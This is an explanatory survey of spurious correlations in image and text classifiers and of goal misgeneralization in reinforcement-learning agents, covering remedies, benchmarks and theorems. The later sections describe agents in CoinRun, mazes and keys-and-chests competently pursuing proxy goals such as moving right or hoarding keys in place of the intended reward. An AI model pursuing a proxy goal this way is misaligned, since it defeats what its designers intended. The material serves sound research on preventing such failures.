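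Across several datasets, networks did better at test time if conflict examples had dominated the loss at some point in training. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate could independently affect both the loss and test performance. Very high rates also make training unstable, so the researchers left out rates at which any run failed or lost a large amount of accuracy.

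### Early loss as a signal

If a network learns the cue first, the examples it gets wrong early in training should mostly be conflict examples. Several remedies use these errors to find conflict examples without group labels. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a first model briefly, treats its mistakes as likely conflict examples, and gives them more weight when training a second model.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition under which this works for very wide networks:

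*β*ₛ(1 − 2*λ*) > *β*꜀

where *β*ₛ and *β*꜀ measure how strongly the cue and the core feature drive early learning. If the condition holds, there is an initial period in which the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess, on matching examples and above it on conflict examples. The factor 1 − 2*λ* is the same initial push as in the table above. With a cue strength of 95%, *β*ₛ has to be only 1.11 times as large as *β*꜀, but at 75% it has to be twice as large and at 60% five times. The theorem doesn't specify how long the initial period lasts.

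Models trained on Waterbirds appear to learn the background before the bird. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on the dataset and, using images of landbirds on land, recorded its outputs for the background and the bird separately. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

Early loss identifies conflict examples poorly when the cue is not much simpler than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested methods that rely on early loss on the staircase data and on a harder set of two-part images, comparing the conflict examples the methods identified with the true ones. The overlap, measured as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either, never reached 0.5, and giving the identified examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The methods did find the conflict examples in the data with short and long products, where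 the cue was much easier. Qiu and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks also favour very simple cues, which would make early loss look more reliable than it is.

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first model must train at least until the end of Phase I, because before that its mistakes may have little to do with the cue. If it trains too long, it may learn the core feature or memorize the conflict examples, and the loss on those examples falls. The learning rate changes how quickly all this happens, so Barsbey and colleagues warn against methods that assume a fixed default pattern of learning.

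Even when measured at the right moment, a high early loss means only that the label conflicts with what the network has learned so far, so mislabeled examples can have a high loss too. Fazla and Hashemi also found that removing the background from a Waterbirds image could change its difficulty score considerably. An unusual bird on its typical background can therefore get a low score, although it would be useful for learning the core feature. With perfect confounding, no example has a spurious cue that conflicts with its label, so a high early loss must have another cause, such as an unclear image.

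## Comparing remedies and checking the benchmark

Ordinary training uses only inputs and labels, which don't show whether a predictive feature is spurious. Every remedy therefore adds either the cue's value in each example, training data from several sources, or an assumption about how networks learn. *NeuronTune* (2025) classifies remedies by how much information about the cue they use, and predicts that those using none will do worse.

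### Remedies that use cue labels

If researchers know the cue in every training example, they can balance the groups, which are the combinations of label and cue. They either sample each group equally often or multiply each example's loss by *N*/*n*, where *N* is the size of the training set and *n* is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, this weighting gives a waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.4.

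Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, minimizes:

max over groups *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ loss(*i*), summed over the examples *i* in *g*

The choice of groups matters as much as the formula. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), group DRO hardly helped on Colored MNIST, with a worst-case risk (expected error) of 0.90 against 0.95 for ordinary training, probably because the groups were the two training sets. Even in the set where colour is less reliable, it gives the wrong label for only 20% of images, against 25% for shape, so the colour rule has the lower worst-case error across the groups. If the groups were combinations of label and colour, the colour rule would be wrong on every image in two of them, and group DRO would favour shape.

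### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs no cue labels, but it needs several training environments, which are sets of data in which the cue has different strengths. It looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimized an approximation called IRMv1:

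Σ over environments *e* of [ *R*ₑ(*Φ*) + *λ* (d*R*ₑ(*wΦ*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

Here *Φ* is the network's output, *R*ₑ is its average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies the output. The derivative is zero only if scaling all the outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. *λ* controls the size of the penalty.

In Colored MNIST, a rule that follows colour should be 80% confident in one training set and 90% confident in the other. At 85% confidence, it is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and its penalty, the sum of the squared derivatives, is 0.015. A rule that follows shape should be 75% confident in both sets, so its penalty is zero. The colour rule has the lower prediction loss (0.85 compared with 1.12, summed over the two sets), so the shape rule has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty only if the penalty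 weight *λ* is above about 19.

The IRM network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% with the colours reversed. Ordinary training scored 17.1% on the reversed colours, and the ceiling was 75%. IRM's theoretical guarantee covers only linear data and requires more environments as the number of features grows, although two were enough in this experiment. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail to find the stable feature, most clearly in their version of the dataset where colour is the stable feature.

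Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, obtained better results on text. They used book reviews, news articles and film plots, and linked the cue to the label in three ways: generating the cue from the label, giving both a hidden common cause, and selecting which examples to keep. When they reversed the link at test, IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 points across all nine combinations of text type and linking method. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

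They also varied how much the cue's strength differed between the two environments. When the strength is the same in both, IRM has no difference to use and behaves like ordinary training. IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

A larger penalty can make a model rely less on the cue but also make it less accurate. In film reviews where an actor's name was the cue, a model with ordinary training scored 29.6 points higher with a helpful name than with a misleading one. IRM with *λ* = 100 reduced that difference to 5.5 points, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. All these experiments trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model. If the whole model were trained, it might have enough capacity to satisfy the penalty and still use the cue.

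### Remedies without cue labels

After its first, brief round of training, Just Train Twice trains a second network with each misclassified example counted *λ*_up times:

*λ*_up × Σ loss(wrong examples) + Σ loss(all other examples)

Learning from Failure trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss function that strengthens its tendency to learn easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first.

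On Waterbirds, the error set in *Just Train Twice* (2021) contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But the paper's figures imply that only about 45% of the set were conflict examples, while just over half were waterbirds on water, where the background helps. Waterbirds are the smaller class, so some of the method's benefit may come from balancing the classes.

According to *Let Samples Speak* (2025), any method for unknown cues has to assume something about the cue. For example, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) assumes that a normally trained network still contains the core feature, as the last-layer experiments suggested. Its method, CHORD, leaves the network's internal features unchanged. It finds candidate cues by comparing several representations of the same images, then tests each candidate in the original network's features.

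*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method designed for fully confounded versions of Waterbirds and other datasets. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on a second, unlabelled set. One might classify by the bird and another by the background. Labelling a few examples from the second set then shows which classifier to keep. The method works only if the unlabelled set contains conflict examples.

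### Early results and stronger baselines

The early results looked strong. *Just Train Twice* reported these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Cue labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
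| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

In MultiNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the cue is negation words. In CivilComments, they judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is mentions of demographic groups.

Some of these gains shrink against a better baseline. When Joshi and colleagues reran the methods on Waterbirds in 2023, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) raised the score of ordinary training from 65.7% to 80.1%. Just Train Twice scored 83.1%, with a spread of 3.5 points between runs, and took five to six times as much computation. Simply balancing the groups gave 88.1%, compared with 85.7% for group DRO.

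Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2020. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM, on the seven DomainBed datasets. No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. However, only one of the seven datasets has a cue whose link to the label changes, so this average is weak evidence about how the methods handle shortcuts.

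Ordinary training has remained competitive on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent specialized methods. The paper also proves that pooling data from different sources is suboptimal when the relation between input and label differs between sources and the model can use information about an input's source.

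Recent results are more mixed when spurious cues are strong. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that use a small amount of unlabelled data from the new setting. Most did poorly on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own method beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST.

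Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies on small image datasets with very strong cues. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did best. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the network's answer flips, then adds such images to the training data. The comparison may understate how well group DRO works, because the researchers applied it to an already biased network, whereas it is normally used from the start of training.

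These results suggest that remedies can help a great deal when a strong spurious cue is the main problem, especially if researchers can identify the cue. The results give little reason to expect the remedies to help on other kinds of changed data.

### Model selection as a source of information

*Just Train Twice* used a validation set with cue labels to tune every method in its table, including methods trained without such labels. The practice continues in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which states that all the methods it compares rely on group information for final model selection.

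DomainBed shows how much the choice of settings can matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings in three ways and averaged the Colored MNIST scores across tests on its three colour strengths.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sets | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training set left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images like the test set | 58.5% | 70.2% |

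IRM has a large advantage only in the last row. When the test colours are reversed, a model that follows colour still scores best on held-out training images, so choosing settings by that score rules out the ones that make IRM work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

Even with cue labels, the choice can be unreliable if conflict examples are scarce. Delzer and Bender kept the same strong cue in their validation data, as would often happen in practice, and found that the smallest groups had too few examples for dependable tuning. They also tried to infer the cue labels by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

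### Three tests of a benchmark

The ranking of remedies also depends on the benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published scores for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. Across methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

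They proposed three tests of whether a benchmark is valid:

1. Ordinary training should fail on some groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. The benchmark should separate good methods from bad ones, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. The benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. They call this convergent validity.

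The third test needs a measure of how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues use a statistic, *K*, for how much the spurious cue adds to a task's difficulty:

*K* = log [ *P*(*Y* | *X*, reweighted model) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, ordinary model) ]

*X* and *Y* are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. The two models are the same network, trained once normally and once with weights that balance the groups. A high *K* means balancing makes the correct labels much more probable. If the published values are averages per image in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the *K* of 1.32 for Waterbirds means balancing makes the correct label about 3.7 times as probable in the worst group.

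Bell and colleagues then plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in *K*. A benchmark's convergent validity is how steeply this agreement falls as the difference grows.

| Benchmark (task; cue) | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best method and its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs; negation) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | group DRO, 75.6% |
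| AvP (animals or plants; continent) | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | group DRO, 91.8% |
| ImageNetBG (objects; background) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT, 78.2% |
| MetaShift (cats or dogs; indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | ReSample, 80.0% |
| Colored MNIST (digits; colour) | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA, 71.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity; group mentioned) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | group DRO, 72.5% |
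| CheXpert (chest X-rays; race and gender) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | CBLoss, 75.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour; gender) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR, 87.8% |
| Citybirds (birds; city or country) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | ReWeight, 90.5% |
| Waterbirds (birds; land or water) | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA, 87.0% |

ReSample and ReWeight balance the groups, CRT and CBLoss correct for unequal classes, and LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, so its cue is not the main source of difficulty, and the best method's worst-group accuracy there was only 37.8%. This may be why the methods rank so differently on NICO++ and Waterbirds.

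ImageNetBG failed all three tests, while MultiNLI and AvP failed only the third. But the version of ImageNetBG in the comparison had no cue labels, so its "groups" were the object classes. Its failure shows only that this version cannot measure reliance on the background, and networks may still rely on it. The tests also have no fixed pass mark. AvP passed the second test with a spread of 2.96, not far above ImageNetBG's failing spread of 2.16.

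### Checking and using *K*

Bell and colleagues checked *K* on altered datasets. *K* rose with cue strength on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds. *K* therefore responds to the cue's strength, its availability and the difficulty of the core feature, but a single value doesn't identify which of these produced it. Citybirds, which they built with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, had the same *K*.

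*K* is probably misleading under perfect confounding. Balancing cannot give weight to groups with no training examples, so both models would follow the cue. *K* could then be near zero even though both models fail completely. Calculating *K* also requires reliable cue labels, and its values are not comparable across different kinds of network.

They advise calculating *K* for one's own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest *K*, and using the method that does best there. They tested this on eight datasets and compared it with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over the valid ones (ReSample). Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best or joint-best result on five of the eight.

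But the evidence for this advice is weak. The largest of those wins was 1.1 points, while on MetaShift following the advice did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. Its average worst-group accuracy over the eight datasets is 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always using ReSample and 71.5% for always using group DRO. It is still sensible to look for evidence in a similar benchmark, but balancing the groups is a good default when cue labels are available.

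### Judging a claimed remedy

In recent work, Fazla and Hashemi select 10% of the Waterbirds training images without using cue labels, then train a network on them in the ordinary way. They report that this raises worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points over standard training.

1. List the information the method uses, including its assumptions. Fazla and Hashemi train one network to capture the cue and a second to learn what the first missed. This assumes that networks learn the cue faster than the core feature. The fairest comparison is with other methods that make similar assumptions and use no cue labels.

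2. Find out how the researchers chose the settings. A validation set with cue labels, or one better balanced than the training data, counts as information about the cue. Ordinary training should get the same validation data, augmentation and number of tuning attempts. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, augmentation alone gained 14.4 points on Waterbirds, more than the improvement claimed here.

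3. Look for tests at several cue strengths, on benchmarks where ordinary training fails. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods still struggle when conflict examples are very scarce, so success at 95% may not carry over to 99%. The cue's complexity should vary too. As the work of Qiu and colleagues showed, methods that rely on early errors can fail when the cue is nearly as complex as the core feature.

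4. Check whether the method works on a cue its developers did not know about. One way to test this is for a second team to plant an extra cue and keep its labels out of both training and tuning. Balancing the groups for a known cue gives no assurance about the extra one, and a method that claims to handle unknown cues should reduce reliance on both.

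## Games in which a proxy goal can be separated from the reward

In a game, a proxy goal plays the role of the shortcut. In the training levels, an agent that pursues it earns nearly the same reward as one that pursues the intended goal. Researchers can separate the two goals by moving an object or changing the number of objects, and the agent's behaviour then shows which goal it follows.

### The formal definition

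Langosco and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the new environment, the agent's reward is low, and pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than an unoptimized policy does. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) To make the second condition exact, they calculate the probability of the agent's trajectory *τ*, its sequence of positions and actions, in two ways:

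*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*
*p*_device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over possible devices *d*

A device is a policy with no particular goal, such as "turn left at every wall". The prior weight of each goal or device is *η*. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if *p*_agent is larger than *p*_device on average over the agent's trajectories. The goals that contribute most to the first sum are the ones the agent is most likely pursuing.

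Researchers checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid with scripted trajectories. One script always took the shortest path to the goal's old position, even after the goal had moved. Another wandered at random unless it came across a path it had memorized. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the first was goal-directed and 0.07 that the second was. In larger games the sums are too big to compute, so researchers infer the goal from what the agent does.

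The second condition separates goal misgeneralization from a loss of competence. In their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent lost competence when they flipped its view upside down, and it got stuck. It misgeneralized its goal when they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order. It still navigated well, but it followed the new partner and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

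Their definition adds a third condition, that brief tuning would be enough for the agent to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. An agent that could never learn to find a moved coin might satisfy the first definition but not this one.

### CoinRun

In their CoinRun experiments, first published in 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and varied the share of levels in which the coin was in a random place instead of at the right-hand end. They measured how often agents died or got stuck on levels like the training ones, and how often agents missed the coin but reached the right-hand end on levels with randomly placed coins.

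Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels (about 2,000) made the second failure much rarer, and randomizing it in a larger share of levels reduced the failure further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end hit it slightly more often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, which used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, an agent of this kind earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Both results suggest that these agents collected most of their coins by accident.

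Shah and colleagues also varied how far from the end the coin could be. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The researchers chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so if the three allowed positions were equally likely, the coin was short of the end in two-thirds of levels. The 20% is a distance, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2% in the original experiment, which is a share of levels.

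### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze where the agent, a mouse, is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

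This is probably because heading for the corner still takes the agent close to the cheese, even though the cheese is rarely in the corner itself when the region is large, so the agent loses little reward in each level by following the proxy goal. How much reward the proxy goal loses matters, as well as how often it loses any.

In a second maze, which had no special location, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The margin of error is about six points, so this agent clearly favoured colour over shape. The training data doesn't show either choice to be wrong, because every rewarded object had been both yellow and a line.

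In the third game, keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Keys are useful only for opening chests, but the agent treated them as worth collecting for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because it came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

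A proxy goal can also work early in an episode and fail later. Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent earns points for collecting apples and loses points when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the difference.

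### The actor and the critic

All the agents Langosco and colleagues trained have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor during training, so one might expect both to learn the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 CoinRun images, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall at the end, which the coin had always been beside in training.

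They then made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor's proxy was "move right", while the critic's was "be at the wall". Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough to correct the behaviour, and inferring the agent's goal from the critic could lead to wrong predictions of what the agent will do.

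### Distinguishing levels

These experiments are hard to compare because they changed the training levels in different ways. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) puts them in a common framework based on regret. An agent's regret in a level is the highest possible expected return there minus the agent's own expected return. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

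A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a chosen amount *C* short of the best return for the true goal. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the same path is shortest for both. Moving the cheese usually makes the maze distinguishing. But if walls completely surround the cheese, every policy earns nothing, and the level provides no evidence about the goal.

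The share of distinguishing levels is *α* in training and *β* after deployment. The training share *α* corresponds to the share of conflict examples in an image dataset, and *α* = 0 means perfect confounding. The dangerous case is when *α* is very small and *β* is large.

### The two theorems

The first theorem covers training that maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the theorem covers any policy whose average return is within a tolerance *ε* of the optimum. Under the theorem, with returns scaled between 0 and 1, if *α* ≤ *ε*, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere and falls more than *βC* short of the best return after deployment.

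The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal. Its loss is zero in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most *α*, which is within the tolerance. After deployment, its loss is more than *C* in a share *β* of the levels.

Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of training levels (*α* = 1%), and a policy earns the best possible return in all other levels but nothing in the distinguishing ones. Its average training loss is at most 0.01, so training to within 0.01 of the optimum does not rule it out. If distinguishing levels make up 95% of levels after deployment and the best return in each is 1, its average loss there is 0.95.

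In the second theorem, the fixed mix is replaced by an adversary, a program that chooses the mix of levels that gives the agent the most regret. The goal of training is then to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, an objective called minimax expected regret. Against the policy in the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, raising the policy's regret from 0.01 to 1.

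According to the theorem, any policy within *ε* of the best worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best return after deployment, whatever the values of *α* and *β*. Because the policy can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that minimum has a regret of at most *ε* on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. With *ε* = 0.01, the loss after deployment is at most 0.01, compared with the 0.95 that was possible before.

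The first theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. The likelihood depends on which goals training tends to find, including any bias toward simpler ones. The second theorem assumes that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, but the reward may be wrong in situations the designers never thought about. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker if the agent sees only part of the level or the adversary is imperfect.

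The adversary has to use regret rather than low reward alone, because reward is also low on unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that minimized the agent's return. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, for most values of *α*, about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The agents then failed even at ordinary mazes. An unsolvable level has no regret because no agent could do better, so an adversary with accurate regret estimates would not favor it.

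### How well regret-based training works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games based on those of Langosco and colleagues:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the maze in the others.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish are together in non-distinguishing levels and usually apart in the others. The reward is for the cheese.
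- **Keys and chests.** There are three keys and ten chests in non-distinguishing levels, and ten keys and three chests in the others.

Domain randomization, the counterpart of ordinary training, samples levels from a fixed mix. The researchers compared it with two kinds of adversary. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the same mix, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but not from non-distinguishing levels.

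Both adversaries need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. The other was the exact value, calculated by a program that solved each level, but such a program would rarely be available in practice. The table shows roughly how large *α* had to be for agents to pursue the true goal. The lowest positive share tested was 0.001%.

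| Game | Domain randomization | Adversaries with estimated best return | ACCEL with exact best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | 1% or less | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | mostly below 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | no clear benefit; ACCEL did worse than domain randomization | 0.001% |

When agents trained with domain randomization failed, they were competently pursuing the wrong goal. They did well in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

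The adversaries helped by increasing how often the agent met distinguishing levels. In keys and chests, they failed to do this when they had to estimate the best return. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. The estimated best return is then too low, the regret looks small, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL's ability to copy levels probably made this worse, since it could also copy the wrong ones.

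At *α* = 0, adversaries that could only replay or copy levels had no distinguishing levels to use. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL found distinguishing levels by itself and prevented goal misgeneralization even at *α* = 0. This approach requires that the simulator can produce such levels and that the edits happen to change the relevant feature.

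### Why there is no single safe percentage

In CoinRun, agents improved greatly when 2% of training levels distinguished the proxy goal from the reward. With domain randomization, the maze with the cheese in the corner needed about 10%, and the maze with the dish needed about 1%. The number of distinguishing levels does not explain the difference either. In the mazes, each update to the agent used 256 levels and 32,768 steps, so a run of 200 million steps used about 1.56 million levels. At *α* = 1%, about 15,600 of these were distinguishing levels, and agents still went to the corner. In CoinRun, about 2,000 distinguishing levels were enough for a large improvement, although the agents probably saw each of them many times.

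The variation depends partly on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input. In the dish maze, this input is a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, and the researchers repeated the dish's grid six times to make it stand out. With one copy, all the methods were somewhat robust even at small values of *α*. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold therefore depends on how the researchers represented the dish.

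At *α* = 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped failing in the dish maze when training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and make it less likely to pursue a proxy goal. But at lower values of *α*, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

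A third factor is which distinguishing levels the training includes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner during training, then tested agents with the cheese placed anywhere, domain randomization did badly at every region size they tried, while some regret-based methods succeeded. Levels where the proxy goal narrowly fails are weaker evidence against it than levels where it fails badly.

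The studies also measure success differently. The CoinRun result is a large drop in failures, while the maze thresholds mark where the return on distinguishing levels becomes high. To find out how many distinguishing levels are enough for a new game, a designer would have to test several values of *α* in that game, with the network and training length they intend to use.

### Learning the goal from unlabelled levels

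Regret-based training needs correct rewards in levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested in *CoinRun* whether an agent could learn the intended goal from new levels without any rewards. Their proprietary method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), resembles the remedy for image classifiers that trains several models to disagree on unlabelled data.

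The agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and ACE stored the images from the agent's first 50 steps without recording any reward. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each function and chose the one for getting the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. In a second version, nobody chose, and the agent maximized the average of the two functions.

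| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without a human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The test used 50,000 levels, so chance in which levels were selected would shift the averages by less than half a point either way. The agents' behavior in individual levels is better evidence of a changed goal than the averages are. In some levels, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

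The size of the effect is less certain. The standard agent's lead of 3.63 points over random movement could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. An invisible-coin test would have been a better baseline because it keeps that skill constant. The ACE agent also had extra practice in the new levels, which may have improved its play as well as its goal. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice with a reward for reaching the end. Even with the human choice, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and it is unclear how many of those failures came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than dying on the way.

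ACE also depends on which two functions it finds. In CoinRun, one of them matched the intended goal, and an image was enough to identify it. In keys and chests, a single image of the agent picking up a key would not show whether its goal was to collect keys or to open chests.

### What a maze agent represents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

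The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the agent had to choose between the cheese and its other goal. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used only three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path, so the choice depended partly on how close the cheese looked. The same network pursued either goal depending on the maze, so it would be too simple to describe the agent as having one wrong goal.

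About halfway through the network, which has 128 channels at that point, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations covering the maze, they found 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese's position. To check whether the agent used this information, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

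The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network. The agent then often went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was much harder to steer to some places, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

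These results resemble the findings on image classifiers that had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. Even in mazes where the agent still went to the corner, it had an internal representation of the cheese and used it. But the cheese had moved within its 5 × 5 region during training, so learning to detect it was useful. An agent that had always found the cheese in the same square might not represent it at all.

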